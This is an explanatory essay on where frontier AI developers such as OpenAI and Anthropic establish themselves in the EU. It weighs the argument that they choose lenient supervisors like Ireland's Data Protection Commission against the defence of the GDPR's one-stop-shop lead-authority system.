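# Where frontier AI developers choose to be supervised and why it matters

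## Who supervises a frontier AI developer, and what makes a choice possible

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have users in most countries but offices in only a few. Many public authorities can act as their supervisors, with powers to demand information, investigate, and order corrections or fines. Some legal systems give the authority in one place the lead over the others, so that companies do not have to answer to each one separately. A company that can choose the place can therefore choose its supervisor. Lawyers use the term "forum shopping" for arranging a company's affairs to fall under a preferred authority or court. The concern is that frontier AI developers might settle where supervision is weakest, while their models affect people everywhere.

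OpenAI has several supervisors, for different reasons. It is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general reviewed its corporate restructuring in 2025. California has authority over what the company does at its San Francisco headquarters. On 15 February 2024, OpenAI made a Dublin subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, the provider of ChatGPT in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) therefore supervises how the company handles the personal data of users in the EEA. Since August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has also had powers over any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, according to *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model for AI Oversight*, by the law firm Matheson.

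A connecting factor is a fact that gives an authority power over a company. OpenAI has four: incorporation (Delaware), place of activity (California), establishment (Ireland) and sales or users (the AI Office). A company can change some of these far more easily than others. Reincorporating in another state takes paperwork and a shareholder vote, and a new establishment takes an office and some people with real authority in it. Changing the place of activity is much harder because it means moving the researchers, and a company can end a connection through users only by giving them up.

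Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the Irish subsidiary is the "controller" for people in the EEA and Switzerland, meaning the company that decides why and how to process their personal data. For everyone else, including people in the UK, the controller is OpenAI OpCo, LLC in San Francisco. The earlier *Europe privacy policy* (2024) named the DPC as OpenAI's lead supervisory authority and sent complaints from the UK and Switzerland to those countries' own regulators. So a user in Lyon and a user in London can use the same chatbot but have different companies responsible for their data, with different regulators supervising those companies.

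### Lead authority, passport, domicile and market-based jurisdiction

Legal systems have a few standard ways of using connecting factors to decide who supervises a company. One is the lead authority, a single national authority that handles a company's cross-border cases for a whole group of countries. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together all the national data protection authorities, gives an example in its *Guidelines 8/2022 on identifying a controller or processor's lead supervisory authority* (2022). A food retailer has shops in several countries and makes all its decisions about customer data in Rotterdam, so the Dutch authority leads for customers in all those countries.

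Finance has a similar arrangement, called a passport, which lets a firm licensed in one EU country do business in all the others. Revolut, the payments company, serves customers across the EU on a Lithuanian banking licence.

Domicile is the state or country under whose law a company is incorporated. A company whose entire staff is in California can incorporate in Delaware, and Delaware law then determines what its directors owe its shareholders.

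Market-based jurisdiction depends on where a company has sales or users, regardless of where it is based. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no office in Italy when the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, acted against it. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the Garante relied on the fact that DeepSeek offered its service to people in Italy, which is enough under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

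The company has some say over who supervises it under lead authority, passport and domicile rules, but almost none under market-based jurisdiction unless it leaves the country.

### The GDPR's one-stop shop, step by step

The lead-authority arrangement that matters most to AI developers today is the GDPR's one-stop shop. If a ChatGPT user in Lyon complains to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, that the chatbot produces false statements about her, and the same practice affects users in other EU countries, the case is cross-border and needs a lead authority.

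The lead authority is that of the EU country where the company has its main establishment, or its only one. Where a company has offices in several EU countries, the main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU. But if another EU office decides why and how to process the data, and can have those decisions carried out, that office counts instead. The company first identifies its own main establishment, and an authority that doubts the choice can challenge it and demand proof. The EDPB lists useful evidence, such as where someone gives final sign-off on decisions about data and where the responsible director sits. Servers alone do not make a main establishment. A company can also have different lead authorities for different activities. For example, a bank that manages its banking data in Frankfurt and its insurance data in Vienna has a German lead authority for the banking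 data and an Austrian one for the insurance data.

This test matters for OpenAI because it has offices in Paris and Munich as well as Dublin, as reported in The Irish Times' *ChatGPT developer OpenAI hires new sales chief for EMEA hub in Dublin* (2026). Ireland's lead role depends on the Dublin company actually making the decisions about European users' data. At the time of the switch, ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported that experts still had questions about American influence over the subsidiary.

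If the DPC leads, it investigates the complaint from Lyon. It has to share relevant information with the "concerned" authorities, and it can ask them for help or run joint operations with them. The official text on EUR-Lex defines an authority as concerned if the company has an establishment in its country, if the processing substantially affects people living there, or if someone has lodged a complaint with it. For a product as widely used as ChatGPT, every authority in the EEA probably qualifies.

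The DPC then sends the other authorities a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", meaning it must dispute whether the company broke the law or whether the proposed measure complies with it, and clearly show what risk the draft poses to people's rights. Complaining only that the fine looks low is not enough. The EDPB (2020) describes agreement as the goal of the procedure in its guidelines on such objections, and notes that authorities often reach it early by exchanging information.

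If other national authorities disagree with the DPC's draft decision, the DPC can revise it, which gives them two more weeks to review it, or keep it as it is. If the DPC rejects an objection, or considers it not relevant and reasoned, the European Data Protection Board must issue a binding decision (EDPB, 2021). Each national authority has one vote. The Board needs a two-thirds majority within one month, or two months for a complex case. If it misses that deadline, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks. The DPC then has a month to issue a final decision in line with the result. The Board can therefore overrule the DPC on a company that chose to be based in Ireland.

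In exceptional circumstances, where people's rights need urgent protection, a concerned authority can act alone and impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months. It can also ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, including when the lead authority has failed to act.

The procedure is vulnerable to delay. The other authorities can object only after the lead authority produces a draft decision, and the GDPR requires only that it do so "without delay". It is easier to overrule a lead that decides too leniently than one that has not yet decided. A new EU regulation, 2025/2518, sets deadlines for the stages of a case, including the draft decision, but according to Matheson it covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027.

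A company with no establishment in the EU gets no lead authority, so every national authority can pursue it separately. DeepSeek is in this position. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported its app to Apple and Google as illegal content, over transfers of users' data to China, without waiting for another country's authority. Italy's ban was still in force a year after it began, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). A company can gain a lead authority by opening an EU office that meets the test, even in the middle of a case. According to JD Supra's summary, the EDPB's view is that pending proceedings then pass to the new lead authority. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary later became decisive in the Italian case against ChatGPT.

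### When the choice does harm

Forum shopping can be harmless. A company that moves from one careful supervisor to another has hurt nobody. For the practice to do harm, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The company can choose, because the connecting factor is something that it can rearrange.
2. The supervisors differ in how likely they are to act, or in how severely they do it. A difference in language or office hours does not count.
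3. The choice binds people elsewhere. If a lenient supervisor's decisions covered only its own residents, they could at least vote for a government that would change it.
4. Moving costs less than it saves.

The last condition can take the form of an inequality. Let *p* be the chance of a penalty over some period and *F* its size, and compare a strict place with a lenient one. With *C* as the cost of moving, the move pays if

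*p*(strict) × *F*(strict) − *p*(lenient) × *F*(lenient) > *C*

In this example with invented numbers, a developer in the strict country has a 30% chance of a €100 million fine over five years, an expected loss of €30 million. In the lenient country it has a 10% chance of a €60 million fine, an expected loss of €6 million, so moving there lowers its expected fines by €24 million. The company should move if it needs only a small office costing €5 million over the five years, but not if the law requires it to relocate a whole management team at a cost of €40 million.

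The GDPR caps fines at 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, as The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* reports. If the company's revenue doubles and actual fines grow in proportion, the saving rises to €48 million. Even the expensive move then pays, because the cost of an office does not rise with revenue. Frontier developers are growing fast, so a relocation test whose cost deters them one year may not deter them a few years later.

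The inequality is incomplete. *F* should also include orders to withdraw a product or retrain a model, which could cost far more than a fine. The cost *C* can also be close to zero, or negative, if the company wants to be in the lenient country anyway for its workers or its taxes. In that case even a tiny difference between supervisors satisfies the inequality, but the company's other reasons are enough to explain the move.

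A company with no EU establishment is exposed to about thirty authorities. Under the one-stop shop, it can end that exposure by establishing itself in any EU country, including the strictest. A developer that went to Dublin would have gained some of the same benefit in Paris, so its choice of Ireland is weak evidence about whether it was looking for leniency.

### Where the developers have settled

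| Developer | Incorporated in | EU establishment | EU data protection lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | Dublin (also Paris, Munich) | Irish DPC |
| Anthropic | Delaware | Dublin (also Paris, Munich) | Irish DPC |
| Google | Delaware | Dublin headquarters | Irish DPC |
| Meta | Delaware | Dublin headquarters | Irish DPC |
| Microsoft | Washington State | Dublin headquarters | Irish DPC |
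| xAI | Nevada | None named in its privacy terms | None named |
| Mistral | France | Paris | French CNIL |
| DeepSeek | China | None; a representative only | None |

The American states listed are those of 2025, and a company can change its state fairly quickly. The evidence for the European columns varies in strength. OpenAI has explicitly named its lead supervisor. The Irish lead for Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, is inferred from its choice of data controller. ConductAtlas' *EEA data controller is Anthropic Ireland Limited* (2026), an archived record of the company's privacy policy, lists the Irish company as controller for the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, and ConductAtlas found the same company in the version that took effect in July 2026. Google, Meta and Microsoft have their European headquarters in Dublin, as Conor Humphries of Reuters noted in July 2026. Google and Meta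 also use Irish companies as controllers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI’s new Dublin office does not resolve any privacy concerns*, while Microsoft's Irish lead is inferred from its headquarters alone.

Mistral is a French company with its registered office in Paris, so it did not need to establish itself elsewhere. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) directs users with complaints to the CNIL.

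Elon Musk's xAI is an exception. Its *Europe Privacy Policy Addendum* (2025) names an American company, X.AI LLC, as the controller for European users and directs users with complaints to their local authority. Yet the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has opened an inquiry into the training of xAI's Grok models, because the training data included public posts from the social network X, which has an Irish company that controls its European users' data. A later DPC inquiry, reported by PBS, concerns sexualised images that Grok made for X users. On this basis, the DPC leads on Grok when the data come through X, but any national authority could act when they come through xAI's own app.

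DeepSeek has appointed the firm Prighter as its EU representative, according to DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026). The GDPR requires most companies that serve people in the EU from outside to appoint a representative, which gives the authorities a point of contact. But a representative is not an establishment, and appointing one does not give the company a lead authority. *DeepSeek One Year Later* raises the possibility that the company was forum shopping in a looser sense, by accommodating some countries' regulators more readily than others. It also offers a more charitable explanation, that a small company under pressure from many authorities at once had to set priorities.

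So Ireland's regulator is the lead data protection authority for five of the eight developers. OpenAI, at least, achieved this with a small office. When the Dublin office opened in September 2023, it had nine job listings and no executive in charge. Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, told Tong (2023), in *OpenAI launches office in Dublin with nine job listings*, that it would not be the European headquarters. Five months later, the Irish subsidiary became the data controller for the whole EEA. Around that time, Techzine counted five openings in Dublin and wrote that the office seemed to be little more than a legal entity's registered seat.

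Kwon said OpenAI chose Dublin because it had workers who knew the culture of companies like Google and Meta, and because Ireland was a good place to engage with Europe on regulation as well as business. Tax played no part, Kwon said, since OpenAI made no profit. ITPro interpreted the later change of controller as an effort to reduce the company's regulatory exposure. Both accounts could be true, because a company would probably talk about "engaging on regulation" whether it wanted a lenient supervisor, an experienced one, or simply one instead of thirty.

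In July 2026 OpenAI leased 88,000 square feet in Dublin's docklands for what it now calls its EU headquarters. It had just over 100 employees in the city and plans to add 250 within two years. IPUT's *OpenAI announces new EU HQ and 250 additional jobs in Ireland* (2026), an announcement from the landlord, lists privacy and legal staff among the new roles. These roles bear on the main-establishment test because they could help show that people in Dublin decide what happens to users' data, which sales roles would not.

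Anthropic is also growing in Ireland. It set up its European headquarters in Dublin in 2024, and in March 2026 it announced 200 more jobs by 2027, which would bring its Irish staff to nearly 300, according to RTÉ's *AI company Anthropic announces 200 jobs in Ireland*. The new roles include legal and compliance, and its office space is due to grow six-fold to 21,000 square feet, according to the state investment agency IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026). Anthropic also has offices in Paris and Munich, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to create 200 jobs in Dublin by 2027* (2026), so whether Ireland leads its supervision depends on the same test as for OpenAI.

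This growth raises the cost of any later move. In early 2024 OpenAI could have placed its European controller in another EU country for roughly the price of a small office. It now has more than 100 people and a large lease in Dublin, with another 250 hires planned. To move the controller, it would have to relocate the people who make the decisions, or hire new ones elsewhere and give them the authority. If the DPC became much stricter, both companies would find it harder to leave Ireland than OpenAI found it to set up there.

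## The view that firms pick lenient supervisors and should lose the choice

Privacy campaigners have argued for years that technology companies settle in Ireland partly because its data protection authority is lenient. The best known is Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer who co-founded the campaign group noyb. In Marketplace's *Is Ireland too economically dependent on Big Tech to regulate it properly?* (2023), he called Ireland a tax-avoiding safe haven for big companies and added that this "includes regulatory matters". Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) makes the same argument. In the Irish Examiner's *Ireland is big tech’s lapdog* (June 2026), he listed OpenAI among the companies that Ireland had lured.

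The view also has supporters in universities and parliaments. In July 2026 about fifty academics signed AIAL's *Open letter calling for Ireland to recuse itself from digital matters*, which says that Ireland's reliance on giant foreign firms creates "insurmountable conflicts of interest". The European Parliament voted in March 2021 to "express great concern" about how the one-stop shop was working, according to ICCL's *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC’s Failure* (2021). In 2022, members of the Parliament visiting Dublin called for an independent review of the DPC, according to Silicon Republic's *GDPR measures are ‘failing’ to reign in Big Tech, report claims*.

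### The host state's incentives

The argument behind these complaints has four premises:

1. The host state gains jobs and tax revenue from the companies.
2. Most of the people whom weak supervision harms live in other countries.
3. The host's authority therefore has weak reasons to act against the companies.
4. Companies can see this, and it influences where they establish themselves.

If all of this is true, companies will tend to end up under the authorities with the least reason to stop them.

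The gains to Ireland are large. Ryan writes that three US firms paid almost half of the country's corporate tax in 2024. Even people who dislike strict enforcement accept this part of the argument. Matthew Lesh of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, told Marketplace that technology employs more than 100,000 people in Ireland and makes up about 16% of its economy. He concluded that the Irish authorities were right to defend it.

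The harm is spread much more widely. Ireland has about 1.2% of the EU's population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some use of personal data does €1 billion of harm, spread evenly across the EU, and that stopping it would cost Ireland €20 million in lost wages and tax. The Irish share of the harm is only €12 million, so an authority that counted only Irish interests would do nothing, although stopping the practice would be worth fifty times its cost to Europe as a whole. If *H* is the total harm, *s* the host's share of it and *L* what the host would lose by acting, a purely self-interested host acts only when

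*s* × *H* > *L*

With *s* at 1.2%, the harm has to be more than 80 times the host's loss before acting pays.

The GDPR requires the DPC to be independent of the Irish government, however. An earlier report in The Express Tribune found no suggestion of government influence on the DPC's cases, but noted that little of the tax from technology companies reached its budget. The government influences the DPC indirectly, by setting its budget and choosing its commissioners, which is why noyb objected fiercely in 2025 when the government picked a former Meta lobbyist as a commissioner.

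It is also unclear how much Ireland would lose. Jim Stewart, a finance professor in Dublin and a long-standing critic of Irish tax policy, told Marketplace that stricter enforcement would not cause an exodus. If he is right, *L* is close to zero and Ireland gains little from leniency. Schrems and Ryan could answer that fear of an exodus is enough to make officials lenient. For AI developers, officials would have to fear an exodus across the whole sector, since the few hundred jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic are a tiny part of the sector's 100,000.

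The best evidence that companies notice any of this is a leaked Facebook memo from 2013, when Ireland held the EU presidency and the GDPR was under negotiation. Computer Weekly's *Facebook asked George Osborne to influence EU data protection law* reports that Facebook claimed to have persuaded Enda Kenny, then the Irish prime minister, to use the presidency to influence the new law. The Irish Examiner's *Enda Kenny refuses to comment on claims in Facebook documents* reports that the memo also mentioned Kenny's "appreciation" for the company's decision to put its headquarters in Dublin. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their successes, so the memo is poor evidence of what Kenny promised, but it is better evidence of what Facebook believed, and the premise is about companies' beliefs. Still, it concerns one company's influence on legislation, five years before the GDPR applied, and no comparable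 document has come out of an AI developer.

### Leniency without bad faith

Schrems does allege bad faith. When the former Meta lobbyist's appointment became public, he said that Ireland had until then "had enough shame to undermine enforcement secretly". But the argument works just as well if everyone at the DPC is honest and hard-working, because having too few investigators reduces the chance of a penalty as effectively as favouritism does.

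Campaigners at first blamed weak enforcement mainly on staffing. ICCL's *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) found that data protection authorities across Europe were underfunded and short of technical investigators. A former DPC employee told ICCL that handling complicated complaints with the authority's old software was "like trying to run your payroll system with an abacus". But by 2023 Ireland's data protection budget was among the five largest in the EU, and Ryan (2023), in *5 years*, concluded that lack of funding was probably not the primary cause of weak enforcement.

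Slow procedure can protect a company for years, even if no one intends it to. European consumer groups complained about Google's location tracking in 2018. The DPC fined Google €400 million over location data in September 2026, after almost a decade, according to *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch* (Rudl, 2026).

A preference for informal dealing has a similar effect. Irish law lets the DPC settle a complaint by "amicable resolution", in which the company satisfies the person who complained. Ryan found that the DPC closed 83% of its cross-border complaints this way. An official could reasonably prefer this, because the person gets a result quickly and nobody goes to court. But a settlement with one user does not establish whether the company may keep treating everyone else the same way. Ryan argues that using settlements for repeat offenders, or where many people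 are affected, goes against the European Data Protection Board's guidelines.

In a case between Facebook and the Belgian authority, Michal Bobek, an Advocate General advising the EU's highest court, considered what should happen if a lead authority failed to act "for lack of expertise and/or staff, or for whatever other reason". In June 2021, the court upheld the one-stop shop but warned that a lead authority that neglected its responsibilities "might encourage the practice of forum shopping" (quoted in Woods, 2021).

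### William Cary's race to the bottom

The classic form of the argument is about American company law. William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made it in a 1974 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Federalism and Corporate Law: Reflections upon Delaware*. In January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange were incorporated in Delaware, one of the smallest states.

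Cary's explanation was that managers usually decide where a company incorporates, and they prefer a state whose law puts few limits on them. Delaware collects a yearly franchise tax from every company incorporated there, so it gains by writing the law that managers want. The shareholders, who mostly live elsewhere and have no vote in Delaware, are left worse off. Other states then loosen their own laws to keep their companies, and standards fall everywhere. Cary called this a "race for the bottom", with Delaware in the lead.

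Irish data protection has the same basic structure, with users in place of shareholders. But the GDPR is the same law in every EU country, so Ireland cannot attract companies by passing a weaker one. Countries can compete only through lenient enforcement, which is harder to detect because a slow investigation could be a favour or just a difficult case. Users also have less protection than Cary's shareholders, who could at least check where a company was incorporated before investing, whereas someone whose old forum posts went into a training set had no similar opportunity.

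Cary proposed federal minimum standards for large companies. They could still choose which state to incorporate in, but they would have much less reason to choose Delaware.

### noyb's complaint against OpenAI

In April 2024, two months after OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary the controller for European users, noyb filed a complaint against the company with the Austrian data protection authority. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI said it could not correct the error.

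noyb argues in the complaint that the Dublin office does not take the real decisions about ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI has no lead authority, and Austria can deal with the case itself. The complaint also speaks of "protection by inaction". A company with an Irish lead can benefit even if the DPC never issues a decision.

The argument about the office was plausible at the time because OpenAI had so few people in Dublin, but the Austrian authority passed the complaint to the DPC later that year. The argument has also become harder to make as OpenAI has hired privacy and legal staff in Ireland. Challenging an establishment works against a company with an empty office, but the company can respond by hiring staff for it, which makes such challenges a weaker way to stop forum shopping.

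A company can also choose when to establish itself in Europe. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that any developer from outside the EEA can launch without a European office, wait to see which authorities open cases, and then establish itself where it prefers before those cases end. PPC Land reported their analysis in June 2026.

### Why AI raises the stakes

Most of these campaigners' writing on AI concerns personal data. In September 2026, noyb accused the Irish presidency, in *EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans* (2026), of proposing that AI companies' interest in profit should override people's fundamental rights. Schrems warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.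 It is difficult to remove the influence of someone's data from a trained model, and fining the developer does not remove it.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to severe harms, such as a model helping someone carry out a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A model released in one country can be in use almost everywhere the same day. If its weights (the numbers learned in training) are leaked or published, nobody can recall them.

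Fines are a poor remedy for such harms, especially when they come late. To a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, a €100 million fine ten years away is equivalent to about €39 million today. Collection takes even longer because an Irish court has to confirm a fine before it becomes payable. By September 2026, companies had paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion that the DPC had imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Even prompt fines are capped, and a serious enough accident could do far more damage than the cap. A slow supervisor is therefore little better than none for harms that nobody can undo, because the supervisor has to act before they happen.

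The host-state argument does not necessarily get stronger as the harm grows, though, because the host's residents would suffer too. Ireland has about 0.07% of the world's population. If the losses were spread evenly across people, a disaster that cost the world €10 trillion would cost Ireland about €7 billion, far more than it could lose by annoying one developer. But the incentive problem returns when the disaster is unlikely. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, Ireland's expected loss is only about €7 million, while the world's is €10 billion. A host that considered only its own interests could rationally tolerate a risk that everyone else would pay a great deal to remove.

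### Taking the choice away

The most direct remedy is a central supervisor, whose authority does not depend on where a company has its office. ICCL warned Irish politicians in 2021 that the European Parliament and the member states were unlikely to give Ireland new powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, unless it handled its existing cases better. The final law gave the European Commission exclusive powers to supervise the very large platforms. In *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook*, De Gregorio and Demková (2025) contrast this with the GDPR's one-stop shop, which they say has led to delays, bottlenecks and forum shopping. They also worry that the Commission may not cope with the extra work. The EU applies the same remedy to general-purpose AI models through the AI Office.

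Some critics who share this diagnosis have not asked for firms to lose the choice. In 2021, ICCL proposed appointing two more commissioners to the DPC and holding an independent review. Schrems has lost hope in supervisory authorities altogether, according to an interview by Dachwitz (2025), *Beim Datenschutz ist Deutschland inzwischen dem Silicon Valley näher*. If the main problem is slow procedure or a preference for settlements, a central supervisor could have the same problem.

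### What the view predicts

If the view is right, companies should move towards lighter supervision. The number of technology companies in Dublin is weak evidence of this, since they had other reasons to go there. Moves to lighter supervision that bring no tax advantage would be stronger evidence, as would departures soon after a host became stricter. The view would be weakened if companies stayed when their supervisor became stricter, or moved to strict places as often as to lenient ones.

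If the view is right, host authorities should also act less often or later than others. A fair test has to compare similar cases, because the DPC handles many of the largest companies and therefore some of the hardest investigations. If the French and German authorities are just as slow with large companies based in their countries, the GDPR's procedure is a better explanation than Ireland's incentives. At least one case already fits the view poorly. Ryan concedes that the DPC moved unusually fast against Grok, although he says the resulting settlement appears to have collapsed.

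Finally, if this view is right, outsiders should have to force the host into stronger decisions. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) reported that the European Data Protection Board had overruled the DPC in 67% of its decisions on EU-wide investigations, demanding tougher action. The direction of these disputes matters more than their number, because authorities that merely disagreed about a new and difficult law would sometimes tell the DPC it had been too harsh. If the host's incentives are the cause, nearly all the pressure should be towards larger fines and stricter orders.

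## The view that a single lead authority works

The DPC denies that it is lenient. Its defenders, who include the Irish government and many of the companies it supervises, argue that the companies came to Ireland for ordinary business reasons, that the DPC became good at supervising them because it had to, and that other European authorities can correct its mistakes. If they are right, there is little forum shopping to stop, and moving supervision to a central body would waste useful experience.

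### Why the companies were already in Ireland

Microsoft opened a plant in Dublin in 1985. Google picked the city for its European headquarters in 2003, and Facebook followed in 2008. The European Commission first proposed the one-stop shop in 2012, and the GDPR did not apply until 2018, so the rule cannot be why these companies came.

Companies had many other reasons to choose Ireland. From 2003 it taxed trading profits at 12.5%, far less than France or Germany. Its people speak English, and companies there can hire from the whole EU without work permits. Once a few large firms had trained staff to run a European business from Dublin, later arrivals could recruit them.

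The timing is somewhat more suspicious than it looks, because the EU's earlier privacy law, a 1995 directive, also gave weight to where a company was established. That is why Max Schrems took his first complaints about Facebook to the Irish authority in 2011. But location mattered less then, because authorities in other countries often acted on their own.

Timing also does not explain the choices of OpenAI and Anthropic, which arrived in 2023 and 2024, when the whole industry knew which authority led. Tax does not explain OpenAI's choice either, if Jason Kwon was right that the company had no profits to tax. The remaining reasons are language and staff. Staff is a good reason, but it is hard to separate from the regulator, because some of the most useful people to hire in Dublin had spent years dealing with the DPC at Google or Meta.

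### Supervision before launch

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in September 2026, describes how the DPC supervises AI and covers the years 2021 to 2025. A specialist unit deals with multinational technology companies, separately from formal inquiries. Companies voluntarily describe a product to the unit before the product starts processing Europeans' data, and the unit looks for problems while the design can still change. The DPC calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". In a sandbox, companies try out something new under a regulator's supervision.

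ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table for its user, went through this process in 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). OpenAI told the DPC about the product in February. The DPC read the company's data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of a planned use of personal data and the measures against them, and asked for a demonstration of the back end to see the safeguards OpenAI had described. It then recommended clearer information for users. OpenAI rewrote part of its help pages, linked to them from the screens that introduce the feature, and added a notice that people should monitor the agent because it would have significant authority to act for them. The product launched in the EU in July.

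All of those changes concern what OpenAI tells its users. The DPC mentions no change to what the agent can do.

LinkedIn changed its plans more. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it planned to start training generative models on its European members' data in November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and the period they would cover, improved its measures for excluding members under 18, and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union content. The DPC then said that it saw no need for further intervention "at present", though it did not approve the plans. It required LinkedIn to report, within five months of starting training, on how well the safeguards worked.

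In the most substantial and most recent example, several companies have committed not to train models on private messages that their AI agents or similar tools could read, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. The companies had planned to do this training, and the DPC had told them it would break the GDPR. The commitments also protect people who write to someone who uses an AI agent, and who would probably never learn that the agent had read their message. The DPC did not name the companies.

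The DPC can escalate if a company ignores a recommendation. Its measures on AI have ranged from recommending that a company pause a launch, as Meta did with its AI training in 2024, to obtaining court orders, according to the Data Protection Commission's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025). Dale Sunderland, one of the three commissioners, said in May 2026 that companies had accepted the recommendations "for the most part". Sunderland's example of an exception was X, which the DPC took to court over its use of personal data to train models, as reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026).

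### About 180 products in five years

From 2021 to 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies it names include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. The list is incomplete and does not include Anthropic. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI now accounts for 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that. By mid-2025 the DPC had made 97 recommendations for improving AI products before they processed anyone's data.

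Transparency came up in 72% of decisions by the DPC's supervision function (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate. For example, explaining how a fraud detector works could help fraudsters evade it. The DPC answered that telling people afterwards never makes up for failing to tell them before.

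The other main issue was "legitimate interests", the part of the GDPR that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights. AI developers rely on it heavily for training. The DPC also reports improvements in the protection of children and in data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than a purpose requires.

All this is the DPC's own account of its work, so it is not evidence of what the DPC let pass. The figure of 97 recommendations comes from an award application. A high rate of acceptance could mean that the recommendations were sensible and the companies cooperative, or that the DPC asked for little. Because the process is voluntary, a company with something to hide could also stay away, although the DPC often makes the first approach. In 2025 it initiated 200 of its 352 supervision engagements with multinational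 technology companies, and the companies initiated the rest.

An outsider would learn more from seeing what the French or Italian authority would have recommended for the same products, or from a list of the recommendations that companies turned down.

### Expertise and a single answer

An authority that sees many similar products should get better at judging them. In 2025, 498 of the DPC's 1,222 supervision engagements were in multinational technology. Meta and LinkedIn both brought it plans to train models on users' posts, so it could compare the two companies' filters and opt-outs.

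Without a lead authority, Europe's thirty or so authorities could divide the 180 products among themselves, but each would review little more than one a year, and few would learn much. Alternatively, they could all review every product, which would take 5,400 reviews.

The DPC's capacity is limited, though. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million for the year, which also had to cover supervision of school cameras, sports clubs and supermarkets. New cases rose by 45% that year, while funding grew by about €1 million, or less than 4%. Sunderland said that leading for Europe under the GDPR was the DPC's top priority and that it needed staff and technical expertise.

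A single lead can also give a company one answer for all of Europe. The DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion on AI models so that the other authorities would share its answers. The opinion, issued in December 2024, covers when a model counts as anonymous, when developers can rely on legitimate interests, and what follows if they trained a model on data they used unlawfully. All the national authorities now take its criteria into account, so a developer can build one objection form for users across Europe instead of thirty.

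The drawback is that an overly lenient answer applies everywhere at once. Neither benefit depends on letting companies choose their supervisor, because a central European authority could also give a single answer and would see even more products than the DPC does. The best reason to prefer the DPC on these grounds is that it already has five years of practice with AI products, which a new authority would need time to match.

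### Enforcing against a local company

The DPC can ask an Irish court for an order against an Irish company, and the company's offices and some of its managers are within the court's reach. An authority with no local company to act against has more trouble enforcing its decisions. The Berlin commissioner had to ask Apple and Google for help with DeepSeek's app. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no EU office, and its chief lawyer called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

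This advantage is clearest for orders to stop doing something. It is less clear for fines, since companies have so far paid only a tiny fraction of those the DPC has imposed. Defenders can reply that appeals are the reason. In June 2025 the DPC fined a Dublin education body €125,000 over a data breach, and a court confirmed the uncontested fine within six months. But LinkedIn, which appealed to the High Court against the DPC in 2024, was still waiting for judgment at the end of 2025.

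A central supervisor would face appeals too. Google fought the European Commission's €2.4 billion fine over its shopping service from 2017 until 2024. But a company appealing against a Commission fine has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so it gains less by dragging the case out.

### The other authorities' vote

Defenders of the lead authority also point out that the Board can overrule it when other authorities object to a draft decision. Often there is no dispute, as in 2025, when the other authorities agreed with the DPC's decision to fine TikTok €530 million for transferring Europeans' data to China. They also sent the DPC 1,015 requests for assistance that year, about four every working day.

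This attention gives the DPC a reason to be strict that the argument from Ireland's economic interests leaves out. "The eyes of Europe are watching us," Sunderland said. An official who wants the respect of colleagues in Paris and Berlin may value it more than a few hundred jobs in the docklands. Defenders can even welcome the Board's frequent rulings against the DPC as evidence that the safeguard works, although campaigners cite them as proof of leniency.

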